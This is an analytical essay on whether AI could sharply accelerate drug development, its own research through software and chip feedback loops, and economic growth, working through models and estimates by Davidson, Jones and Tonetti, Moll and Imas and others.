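The Covid vaccines show how much the slow steps in medicine can be sped up. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and the FDA authorised it that December. The company overlapped trial phases that usually follow one another, and the US government paid for manufacturing before anyone knew the result. But the speed also depended on how fast the virus was spreading, which let a trial with 30,000 volunteers record enough infections within months to test the vaccine. A trial for a slowly progressing disease would not have that advantage.

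Better simulation could eliminate some tests. Since 2022, US law has no longer required animal tests before human trials, so a company can offer other evidence, such as computer models. But the models can't yet replace most experiments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that systems for predicting how cells respond to drugs still need experimental validation. Improving the models also requires data from experiments, which robots could supply by working day and night. But robots can't make the cells grow faster, and human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide.

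Suppose discovery is instant, laboratory safety tests and the regulators' review take six months each, and one continuous three-year trial replaces the three phases. A drug would then take four years instead of 13.5, about 3.4 times as fast. To get the tenfold gain Amodei expects, researchers would also have to run many more trials at once or choose much better drugs.

The hardest step to shorten is waiting for a slow disease to develop. A trial of a drug that prevents dementia over ten years takes ten years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign that the drug is working. In 2021, for example, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared a protein called amyloid from patients' brains, although trials had given conflicting results on whether it slowed their decline. Biogen gave up on the drug in 2024 without completing the further trial that the FDA had required.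 AI could help by finding signs that predict patients' health more reliably, but researchers would first have to follow some patients long enough to check the predictions.

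## When mutual help between software and chips becomes runaway growth

AI researchers run their experiments on computers, so they don't have to wait for patients as medical researchers do, and the software they produce can help with the next experiment. AI therefore has a better chance than most fields of speeding up its own progress enough to keep accelerating.

### Three loops

Better chips let AI researchers train larger models and run more experiments for the same money, and better AI can help engineers design chips. The best-known example is AlphaChip, a program that arranges the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory, so that the wires between them are short. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described it in 2021 and reported that it did in under six hours a job that took human experts months. Google has since used it for several generations of its AI training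 chips. Other chip designers dispute how much better it is than older layout software, and layout is only one of many steps in making a chip.

AI can also improve AI software directly. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had sped up an important operation in training its Gemini models by 23%. This cut total training time by 1%, which is consistent with Amdahl's law if the operation is a small part of training.

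These loops run at different speeds. In the software loop, a better algorithm can go into the next model as soon as someone writes it. In the chip-design loop, a better design must be manufactured and tested, which usually takes more than a year. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots help build more chip factories, each of which takes several years. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that loops outside algorithms may take five to 20 years to have their effect, compared with a few months for algorithms.

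### The condition for two technologies

Let S be the level of AI software and H the level of chips. Each has diminishing returns, as in the one-technology equation from the first section, but each also gets help from the other:

growth rate of S = S^(−b₁) × H^(c₁)

growth rate of H = H^(−b₂) × S^(c₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ measure diminishing returns in software and chips, and c₁ and c₂ measure the spillovers between them. Making chips 1% better speeds up software research by c₁%, and making software 1% better speeds up chip research by c₂%.

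Software's growth rate rises only while the help from chips outweighs software's own diminishing returns, and the same is true for chips:

c₁ × (growth of H) > b₁ × (growth of S)

c₂ × (growth of S) > b₂ × (growth of H)

Multiplying the two lines together cancels the growth rates and leaves the condition that Davidson and colleagues derive for two technologies:

c₁ × c₂ > b₁ × b₂

If either spillover is zero, the left side is zero, so one-way help cannot make growth explode. This matters because many links between technologies in the patent data run mostly one way.

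Suppose b₁ is 1 for software, b₂ is 0.2 for chips, and c₁ is 0.6. The right side is then 0.2. If c₂ is 0.5, the left side is 0.3 and growth explodes. If c₂ is 0.2, the left side is 0.12 and growth slows. The table shows the growth rate of chips in each case, starting at 30% a year (compounded continuously). Software starts at 16% in the first case and 20% in the second, which keeps the ratio between the two growth rates constant.

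| Year | Growth of chips when c₂ = 0.5 | Growth of chips when c₂ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 38% | 25% |
| 25 | 60% | 20% |
| 40 | 150% | 17% |
| 50 | infinite | 15% |

Neither technology could accelerate alone in either case.

### Adding automation and money

The spillovers become stronger as machines do more of the research. Suppose AI systems do a share f₁ of the tasks in software research and f₂ of those in chip research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. The amount of work the AI systems get through depends on both the software and the chips they run on. If chips get 1% better, software research therefore speeds up by f₁%. If software gets 1% better, software research also speeds up by f₁%, which offsets some of software's diminishing returns. The condition becomes

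f₁ × f₂ > (b₁ − f₁) × (b₂ − f₂)

Multiplying out the right side and rearranging gives a simpler form:

f₁/b₁ + f₂/b₂ > 1

The importance of automating a field is one divided by its diminishing returns. With the values in the example, automating 1% of chip research matters as much as automating 5% of software research, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find by much less in chips than in software.

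Davidson and colleagues also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more machines. General research, meaning research outside software and chips, raises output by making the whole economy more productive. Automating production raises output because machines then do some of the work. With their main estimates, growth explodes if

1 × software + 5 × hardware + 0.53 × general research + 1 × production > 1

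where each word stands for the share of that field's tasks that machines do.

If machines do 20% of the tasks in all four fields, a 1% rise in computing power will, over time, make software 0.2% better, chips 1% better and general technology about 0.1% better, and raise production by another 0.2%. Together these gains add about 1.5% to computing power, more than the original 1%, and the next round adds even more. At 10% automation, a 1% rise in computing power leads to a further rise of only 0.75%, so the gains shrink with each round.

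Growth becomes runaway once about 13% of the research in each of the four fields is automated. Automating 20% of chip research would also be enough, even if people did all the other research. If only software research were automated, all of it would have to be, and that would only just reach the threshold. A small error in the software estimate could therefore change the conclusion about whether AI software can take off without better or more chips.

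These shares are easy to misread. If AI writes 90% of a company's code, it may still do much less than 90% of the research, because people may choose the experiments and interpret the results. Automating 5% of production means automating 5% of the work in the whole economy, including building, cooking and nursing.

### Where the numbers come from

The estimates of diminishing returns come largely from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, which compares how fast various technologies improved with how fast research effort grew. When both grow steadily, b is the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of the technology. For example, research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, so b is 7/35, or 0.2.

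| What researchers improved | b | Weight in the condition (1/b) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 5 |
| TFP of the semiconductor industry | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| US farm productivity | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| TFP of the whole US economy | 3.1 | 0.32 |

A weight of 0.53 for general research corresponds to a b of about 1.9, which is lower than the 3.1 in the last row. But b depends on the units, and it is smaller if we measure technology by how much it multiplies the work of labour instead of by TFP.

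The choice between the first two rows matters much more. Transistor counts are a better measure of chips than of what customers get from them, and using the TFP estimate instead lowers the weight on hardware from 5 to 2.5. The next table shows the total for each combination of automation shares. The total has to exceed 1 for runaway growth. The last column gives the time to infinite growth in simulations Davidson and colleagues ran with their main estimates.

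| Automation shares | Total, hardware weight 5 | Total, hardware weight 2.5 | Simulated time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% everywhere | 0.75 | 0.50 | none |
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | 0.75 | 16 years |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | 1.01 | 9 years |
| 100% of software, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | 1.20 | 6 years |

With the lower weight, 15% automation everywhere would no longer cause an explosion, and 20% would barely cause one. Full automation of software with 5% automation elsewhere would still cause one.

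That last case also explodes soonest, although its total is lower than the total for 20% everywhere. The total determines whether growth explodes, but the timing depends largely on the starting growth rates. A loop that runs mainly through software starts at a higher rate because AI software has been improving much faster than chips or the rest of the economy.

Davidson and colleagues set these rates to match recent trends in AI. If every process in the model ran at half the speed, the condition would stay the same but each date would be twice as far away, so six years would become 12 and 16 would become 32. The count also starts only when machines reach the given automation shares, which may be far off. Chip factories take time to build, which is another reason to expect the real process to run later than a smooth equation suggests.

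Bloom and colleagues did not study AI software, and the evidence for its weight of 1 is weaker.

### A race between automation and weak links

Assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks simplifies the condition for runaway growth, but it also makes the condition easier to meet. Jones and Tonetti argued for a value well below 1, which would make the tasks that people still do weak links as computers improve.

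The production formula from the section on the slowest link shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, machines do half of all research tasks, and a 1% rise in computing power initially speeds up research by 0.5%. In the middle column of the table, machines never learn new tasks. The last column shows how many tasks they would have to do to keep the effect at 0.5%.

| Computing power | Effect of 1% more computing power, if machines still do half the tasks | Share of tasks machines must do to keep the effect at 0.5% |
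|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 76% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 99% |

If the set of automated tasks stays fixed, the feedback loop between software and chips soon becomes too weak to matter. The loop keeps going only if the share of tasks left to people shrinks about tenfold each time computing power grows a hundredfold, or about 25-fold at an elasticity of 0.3.

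Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The arithmetic supports this but doesn't show whether automation will advance that fast. AI systems have learned new tasks quickly in recent years, partly because better computers helped developers train them, and the same could be true of the remaining tasks. But the last few per cent of tasks may be the hardest to automate, in which case growth would speed up for a while and then slow down.

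Cunningham and colleagues describe another way that progress could fall short of runaway growth. AI may keep getting better at narrow work, such as making a program run faster when a test can score each attempt, without getting much better at finding new kinds of improvement. Progress would then look explosive on benchmarks for AI research, but much less so in the rest of the economy.

### Can AI research speed up without more chips?

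If AI did all the thinking in software research, human labor would no longer limit progress, but computing power might. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, so a million AI researchers sharing the chips that a thousand people use today would spend much of their time waiting for results.

If computing power stays fixed, how far extra thinking can speed up research depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. If each accounts for half the cost of research and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited thinking would only double the speed of research. If the elasticity is above 1, there is no such limit.

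Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in 2025, using data on staff, wages and computing power at four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). They found an elasticity well above 1 when they compared researchers with total computing power for research, but close to zero when they compared researchers with the number of experiments the companies could run at the scale of the largest current models.

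The same data can support both answers. Suppose, for example, that computing power gets ten times cheaper relative to wages, companies buy 100 times as much of it per researcher, and training the largest models takes 100 times as much.

| | Computing power | Full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price compared with wages | falls tenfold | rises tenfold |
| Amount per researcher | rises 100-fold | stays the same |
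| Implied elasticity | 2 | 0 |

In the first column, companies seem to replace people with computers readily when computers get cheaper. In the second, they keep the same number of experiments per researcher even though experiments have become much more expensive, as if extra researchers and extra experiments were useless without each other.

How much researchers can learn from small experiments determines which column to believe. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a model works on each piece of text. To illustrate with invented figures, this design might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A researcher who can run only small experiments could easily discard the idea.

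The objection is not decisive, because better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If an algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model, the same chips can train two models of that quality. Better AI researchers might also choose experiments more carefully, or learn more from each one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* accepts that limited computing power would slow research, but argues that there are plausible ways around it. On this view, AI could become far more capable within months of automating its own development, even on a fixed number of chips.

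The main evidence for this is that AI software has improved faster than the effort going into it has grown. Forethought's researchers estimate a number r, which is roughly

r = growth of software efficiency / growth of research inputs

The quantity r equals 1/b, the weight on software in the full condition, so if AI does all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1. Forethought finds that r is probably above 1, but the weight in the model is 1, exactly at the threshold for acceleration.

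But companies were buying many more chips while they made these gains. Davidson explains how this can inflate r. Suppose a company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ calculations, and a better one in 2026 with three times as many. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ calculations to match the new model, the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if they are only 2.5 times as efficient when training with 10²⁵ calculations, part of the measured gain came from having more chips.

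With these figures, the growth of software efficiency falls by about a quarter, so an apparent r of 1.2 would really be about 0.9, below the threshold. Outsiders don't know how companies measure progress, but Davidson expects the error to be small in practice because companies probably do so every few months, before their training runs have grown much. If the error shrinks in proportion to the time between measurements, an apparent r of 1.2 would really be about 1.13 with measurements every three months.

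Estimates of software progress are also very uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the computing power needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold or more. Changing some statistical assumptions can shift an estimate almost tenfold. Raising the estimated yearly gain from threefold to tenfold is enough to double r.

Better data may account for most of the gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If AI can write and select training data itself, the loop could produce more of these gains. But if the improvement came from collecting more text written by people, it will be harder to repeat,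 and the estimate of r leaves out an important input.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in November 2025 that this debate rests on shaky data and needs experiments, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. For example, a company could give similar research teams very different amounts of computing power and compare how much they discover. That would measure the elasticity much more directly than old records of wages and chip purchases.

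Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how strong the loop is now, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI's abilities into one score. They calculate that each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, ten extra points would make research 2.4 times as productive, but progress would accelerate only at about four times. The 9% is an average, and they find that it has been rising, so the threshold may not be far away.

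### Did AI research start to accelerate in 2026?

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released data that at first sight seem to show the loop at work. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents a record of the company's *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted companies to use the measure to set shared safety standards.

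To calculate the loss, researchers show the model text it has not seen and record the probability it gives to each correct next piece. They then take the negative logarithm of each probability and average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the correct piece a 50% probability would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51.

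In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 models since GPT-3.5 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The models' loss on code from OpenAI's own files fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A typical probability of 50% for the right answer would rise in a year to 51% at the old rate and 58% at the new one.

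This is surprising because the usual scaling laws predict that the loss will fall a little less each year if companies increase the computing power for training by a steady percentage. Something other than steady growth in chips must have changed.

AI-assisted research is one possible explanation, but the timing doesn't fit a gradual feedback loop very well. In the growth equation, feedback raises a technology's growth rate only as the technology itself improves. If b is −0.1, the technology has to improve almost 300 million-fold before its growth rate is seven times as high. Even if b is −1, it has to improve sevenfold. An abrupt change in one month looks more like the effect of a new or delayed input. Feedback could still have caused it if AI agents became good enough around that time to take over many research tasks at once.

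A less exciting explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous researcher gw (2026) notes that the company had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model released around the time of the change as the result of two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI could then also pretrain on chips it had not previously been able to use well for that purpose.

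The record fits this account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then started to improve again with GPT-5.3. Over the whole period, the loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, so the recent pace is about three times the average instead of seven. A backlog of good ideas could plausibly cause a burst of that size, which would end when the backlog ran out.

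The chart may also make the improvement look more remarkable than it is. The set of test files is small, and the models split text into pieces in different ways, which can change the score. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Raschka wants to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis. Without that, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, and only better methods are relevant to the software loop.

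Loss also leaves out the later stages of training, most importantly reinforcement learning, in which developers reward models for succeeding at practice tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Capability therefore improved a great deal while loss barely changed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, presents Anthropic's loss curve and lists leaving out the second stage of training as a limit of the measure.

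Capability scores don't show the same break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR researchers proposed on 5 December to explain this. Some models may gain more than others from writing longer answers, so a model's score would depend on more than how well it predicts text.

The scores do show earlier breaks, which some people attribute to AI helping with AI research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, suggests instead that OpenAI and Anthropic may each have sped up once, when they began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If AI agents were the cause, the first break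 should not have happened, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to help much.

Fast progress does not by itself show that growth is runaway. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the strength of the feedback loop with a "reproduction number", like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI. More productive researchers can speed up progress without changing this number, just as arriving travellers can add many cases of a disease without changing how many people each patient infects.

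To estimate the number, outsiders need to know what went into each model as well as how good it was. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders could use those figures to test the explanations for 2026. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its models' loss should soon fall more slowly again. If the loop has become self-sustaining, progress should keep speeding up even in a year when the company adds no researchers or chips.

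## How fast AI could raise economic growth if weak links remain

AI research is a small part of the economy, so it could speed up greatly while most other work carried on as before. The effect on overall growth depends on how quickly machines take over other tasks, how much faster machines improve than people, and how much the remaining human tasks limit output. Jones and Tonetti estimated the first two from US data since 1950 and based their elasticity of substitution between tasks (0.3) on other studies. They then used their weak-links model to simulate future growth.

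### Where past productivity growth came from

In the model, a firm moves a task from a worker to a machine when the machine becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the firm gains nothing at first. The gain grows later as the machine keeps improving. If machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, a machine's productivity relative to a worker's doubles in about twenty years.

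Jones and Tonetti split productivity growth into two parts:

TFP growth = improvement of people and other sources + (capital's share of income × machines' lead)

In American private business, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital's share of income averaged 35%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. Multiplying that by 35% gives about 1.3 points, which leaves no TFP growth to attribute to improvements in people or to other sources. This doesn't count the effect of longer schooling, which the official TFP figures already remove. Jones and Tonetti also think a graduate today would probably not be much better than one from 1950 at writing an essay without a computer.

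They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same pace after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87% of the TFP growth would have disappeared. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements in those machines would have added little to growth. For individual industries, they assume that no more tasks were automated after 1987. At least 57% of TFP growth would then have disappeared for cars, 50% for retail and software, and 20% for computers.

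Most of the growth therefore came from machines taking over new tasks. Fast progress on a fixed set of tasks added little, as the economists in this dispute would expect. The calculation probably exaggerates how much growth would have been lost if automation had stopped, because it assumes that inventors would have kept improving the same machines at the same rate, when many of them would have switched to something more useful.

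### Asking ChatGPT about automation

No statistical office records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. They had it list 100 or more essential tasks per industry, such as engine assembly for cars, and estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year.

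In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called this step the key "weak link" in their results. In their published instructions for the car industry, they told ChatGPT to consider what fraction of *farms* had automated each task, presumably a leftover from the farming version. The list also includes only tasks that existed in 1950. If people have taken on new kinds of work since then, the share of tasks done by people has fallen more slowly than the list suggests.

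The measured rate of automation determines how much of the rise in labour productivity the model attributes to automation. When people do fewer tasks, each remaining task gets more labour. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, a 1.7% yearly fall in the share of tasks done by people raises labour productivity by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year. Productivity in the data rises by 2.3% a year, so automation explains all of it. If the true rate of automation is half as high, it explains only 1.2 percentage points, and the other 1.1 must come from people getting better at their work or from other sources.

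The table shows what this does to the results for private business.

| | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement of people and other sources, at most | 0.4% a year | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead, at least | 2.2 points a year | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

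A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti don't report a loss for the last column, but multiplying a lead of 0.1 points by capital's recent share of 42% gives only 0.04 points a year, or about 3% of TFP growth. These are minimum figures, so the true loss could still be large, but the data would no longer show it.

The 87% therefore depends far more on ChatGPT's answers than on the elasticity, which gets most of the attention. The figures above are from the March draft of *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). In the January draft, the estimated loss was essentially all TFP growth and the lead was at least 5 points. The newest version came out on 23 November, and the figures may have changed again.

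### Two simulations

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks in both production and research. Output rises, and a fixed share of it pays for more research.

In the paper's first simulation, machines keep the lead they have had since 1950, and growth in income per person rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. The paper also says income in 2060 will be 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant, but this doesn't fit the growth rates. Even a steady rise to 2.5% by 2075 would add only about 7% to income by 2060, so 13% is probably the figure for about 2075.

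In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Economic growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% in 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. In slides from May, Jones gives higher growth figures for this scenario, including 13% in 2040.

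Actual growth since 2020 has been far below 4 or 5% a year, so the economy is behind this schedule. If it switched to the faster path today, growth would reach 6% in about 2036 and explode in the mid-2060s.

Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes. Jones (2026) writes in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of the published essay, that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, though this would take decades. Jones has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 to work for Anthropic, which made contact after the essay was in proof.

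The simulations end so differently because the feedback is stronger in the second. In the first, a 1% rise in output funds enough research to raise output by another 0.95% in the long run, just short of the 1% needed for an explosion. In the second, the further rise is 2.06%. Even then, the explosion takes about 40 years because machines first have to take over the tasks that hold output back.

With feedback of 0.95, a population growing by 1% a year eventually produces income growth of

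0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95) = 19% a year per person

The economy would approach this rate only in the distant future, and the rate is too sensitive to the strength of the feedback to take seriously as a forecast. Feedback of 0.90 would give long-run growth of 9%. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is twice the true rate, Jones and Tonetti's rough formula gives feedback of about 0.57 and long-run growth of 1.3%. If the productivity growth that automation no longer explains is attributed to people, those figures become about 0.77 and 3.3%.

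### If people always do 3% of the tasks

Jones and Tonetti also run each simulation assuming that machines never learn 3% of tasks. They suggest that people may keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class.

In this version, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5% a year, well below today's growth rate of 2%. But in the first simulation, growth over the next 75 years looks the same as it does when machines eventually do everything.

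The production formula shows why. People now do 19% of the tasks and receive 58% of income. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at everything except the last 3%, and all workers move into that 3%. Even if people get no better at any task, income per person rises by a factor of

(0.19/0.03)^(1/0.7) × (1/0.58)^(0.3/0.7) ≈ 18

The first part comes from having over six times as much labour for each human task, and the second from the machines' tasks becoming free. At 2% growth, an 18-fold rise takes about 145 years. The permanent weak links have little effect until the economy gets fairly close to that level, and until then income data can't show whether they exist. If everything improves like computing, income in 2050 would be about 13 times its 2020 level, so the limit would start to constrain growth around then.

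The factor of 18 assumes that every worker is equally good at every remaining task. If few former accountants make good electricians, the economy would slow down sooner.

### Robots by 2030

An essay on the blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest scenario. It attributes nearly all of the difference to robots. The blogger expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and thinks Jones's slow scenario implies a date in the 2040s or later.

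The argument is that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned from one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading slowly more than 20 years after driverless cars completed a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. This is a reasonable warning that the last few per cent of a task can be slow to automate, although most of those years came before general-purpose AI. Bayesian Investor's main evidence for fast automation is that AI can complete increasingly long tasks on a computer, but extending that trend to work such as nursing and wiring is a prediction.

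Bayesian Investor also claims that these assumptions would give similar forecasts if someone put them into Jones's model. We can check this roughly. When machines do all the work, output is proportional to the amount of capital, so

growth = improvement in machines + (share of output invested × output per dollar of capital) − share of capital that wears out

Jones and Tonetti assume that a fifth of output is invested, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that capital is initially worth 2.5 years of output, so each dollar of capital initially produces 40 cents of output a year. The table shows the case where machines take over everything in 2030 and then improve at a constant rate.

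| After machines take over in 2030 | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve at their past rate (4.1% a year) | 7% | 11% |
| Machines improve as in the computer industry (10% a year) | 13% | 27% |
| Same, but each dollar of capital yields only 20 cents at first | 9% | 16% |
| Same as the second row, but 40% of output goes into investment | 21% | 48% |

The claim is about right, but robots alone would not produce the forecast of 30% by 2040. The model supports that forecast if robots arrive on time and all machines then improve like computers, or if people invest much more. The third row may be more realistic than the second, because the new machines must do the workers' jobs as well as their own, which could take much more capital per dollar of output. The table leaves out the feedback from output to research, which would raise the later figures.

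Bayesian Investor says the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. This is true in the model, where all machines improve at the same rate. If chips improve by 30% a year and cranes by 1%, cranes will make up a growing share of the cost, and a low elasticity will again pull growth down towards the slower rate. The essay accepts that other limits, such as energy, will remain after 2030. The forecast therefore depends on those limits being much looser than the limit on human labour is now.

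### Could AI change the model's constants?

Coey objects that there is nothing particularly "AI" about Jones and Tonetti's model. Its single stock of ideas improves everything at once, and its constants describe the past. Coey was responding to the January draft, but the objection also applies to the later one.

AI could make research easier by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. In the growth equation, b measures diminishing returns, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 3 for ideas. Lowering b to 2.8 raises the feedback in the first simulation from 0.95 to 1.02, enough to make growth explode eventually. But feedback of 1.02 builds up so slowly that the next few decades would look almost the same. b would have to fall below 1.4 to match the feedback in the second simulation.

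Faster automation would have a larger effect. Coey expects firms to aim their research at the weak links, because fixing them is most profitable. If this doubled the rate at which tasks done by people disappear, from 1.7% to 3.4% a year, the rough formula gives feedback of about 1.8. ChatGPT estimates that the rate at software companies has averaged 3.2% since 1987, so 3.4% for the whole economy isn't absurd.

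Coey would also add "digital workers", copies of AI systems that firms can multiply far faster than the human workforce can grow. In the model these would be another kind of machine. They would raise growth while they took over office work. But they can't do physical tasks such as lifting a patient, so those tasks would then hold output back unless robots improved too.

Coey also suggests that AI and people may do the hardest tasks together. This matters most if machines never learn the last 3% of tasks. If AI helped people improve at those tasks by 2% a year instead of 0.5%, long-run growth would also be 2% a year.

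Davidson and colleagues' model of software and chips gives AI its own feedback loop, as Coey wanted, but it uses an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which makes weak links less limiting than a lower elasticity would. A model with both a separate AI feedback loop and an elasticity well below 1 would test the disagreement better than a model with only one of these features.

### The case for 4 or 5%

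In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but they call annual economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 or 5% a more reasonable baseline. They cite much higher predictions from people in the industry. Dario Amodei has mentioned 10 to 15% a year, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic an economy that doubles repeatedly during the 2030s.

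Moll and Imas recommend asking how much richer we will be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate.

| Yearly growth | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

This exercise helps catch careless forecasts, but it mostly tests whether a number feels strange. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades after 1980, and few people in 1980 would have guessed that it would become 17 times as large. China was mainly adopting existing technology, which is easier than inventing new technology, but its growth shows that a country can build factories, roads and power stations at that pace when it knows what to build.

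Moll and Imas accept that a textbook model can produce a growth explosion, for the reason given in the section on robots: machines that replace workers remove the shortage of labour. They argue that in practice this requires five things, all at once:

- machines take over work quickly in the whole economy
- people keep spending heavily on the things machines produce
- firms have customers and are willing to invest
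- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain
- AI also makes technology itself advance explosively.

Weak links affect the second condition. Growth in real GDP is roughly the average growth of everything people buy, weighted by how much they spend on it. If people spend 10% of their income on goods and services that AI makes, and the amount they buy grows by 50% a year, this adds 5 percentage points to growth. If prices fall so fast that the spending share drops to 4%, the same 50% adds only 2 points. Spending on computers has followed this pattern since 2000. People would spend the savings on things like care, land and live performances, whose supply grows slowly.

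The fourth condition is less familiar in growth economics. In a related point, Jones says that weak links may delay AI's benefits but speed up its harms, because an attacker has to break only one link. A hacker who shuts down the payments system for a week can stop work in industries that AI has barely changed.

The claim that all five conditions must hold is too strong, at least in the simple model. If machines did all the work, each dollar of capital yielded 40 cents a year and people invested 40% of output, the economy would grow by 0.4 × 40% − 5% = 11% a year without any technical progress. The fifth condition would then be unnecessary. But this example depends entirely on the first condition, and machines seem unlikely to take over the whole economy within 15 years unless technology also advances extremely fast.

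Moll and Imas have bet that US income per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. If growth reached 12% in 2032, they would still win the bet, even though their main claim would be wrong.

Other estimates are lower. Jones and Tonetti cite Acemoglu's 2024 calculation that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of its empirical assumptions and got 0.7 points. Acemoglu's estimate looks too low now that AI can do much more than it could in 2024, although productivity figures up to 2026 don't clearly refute it.

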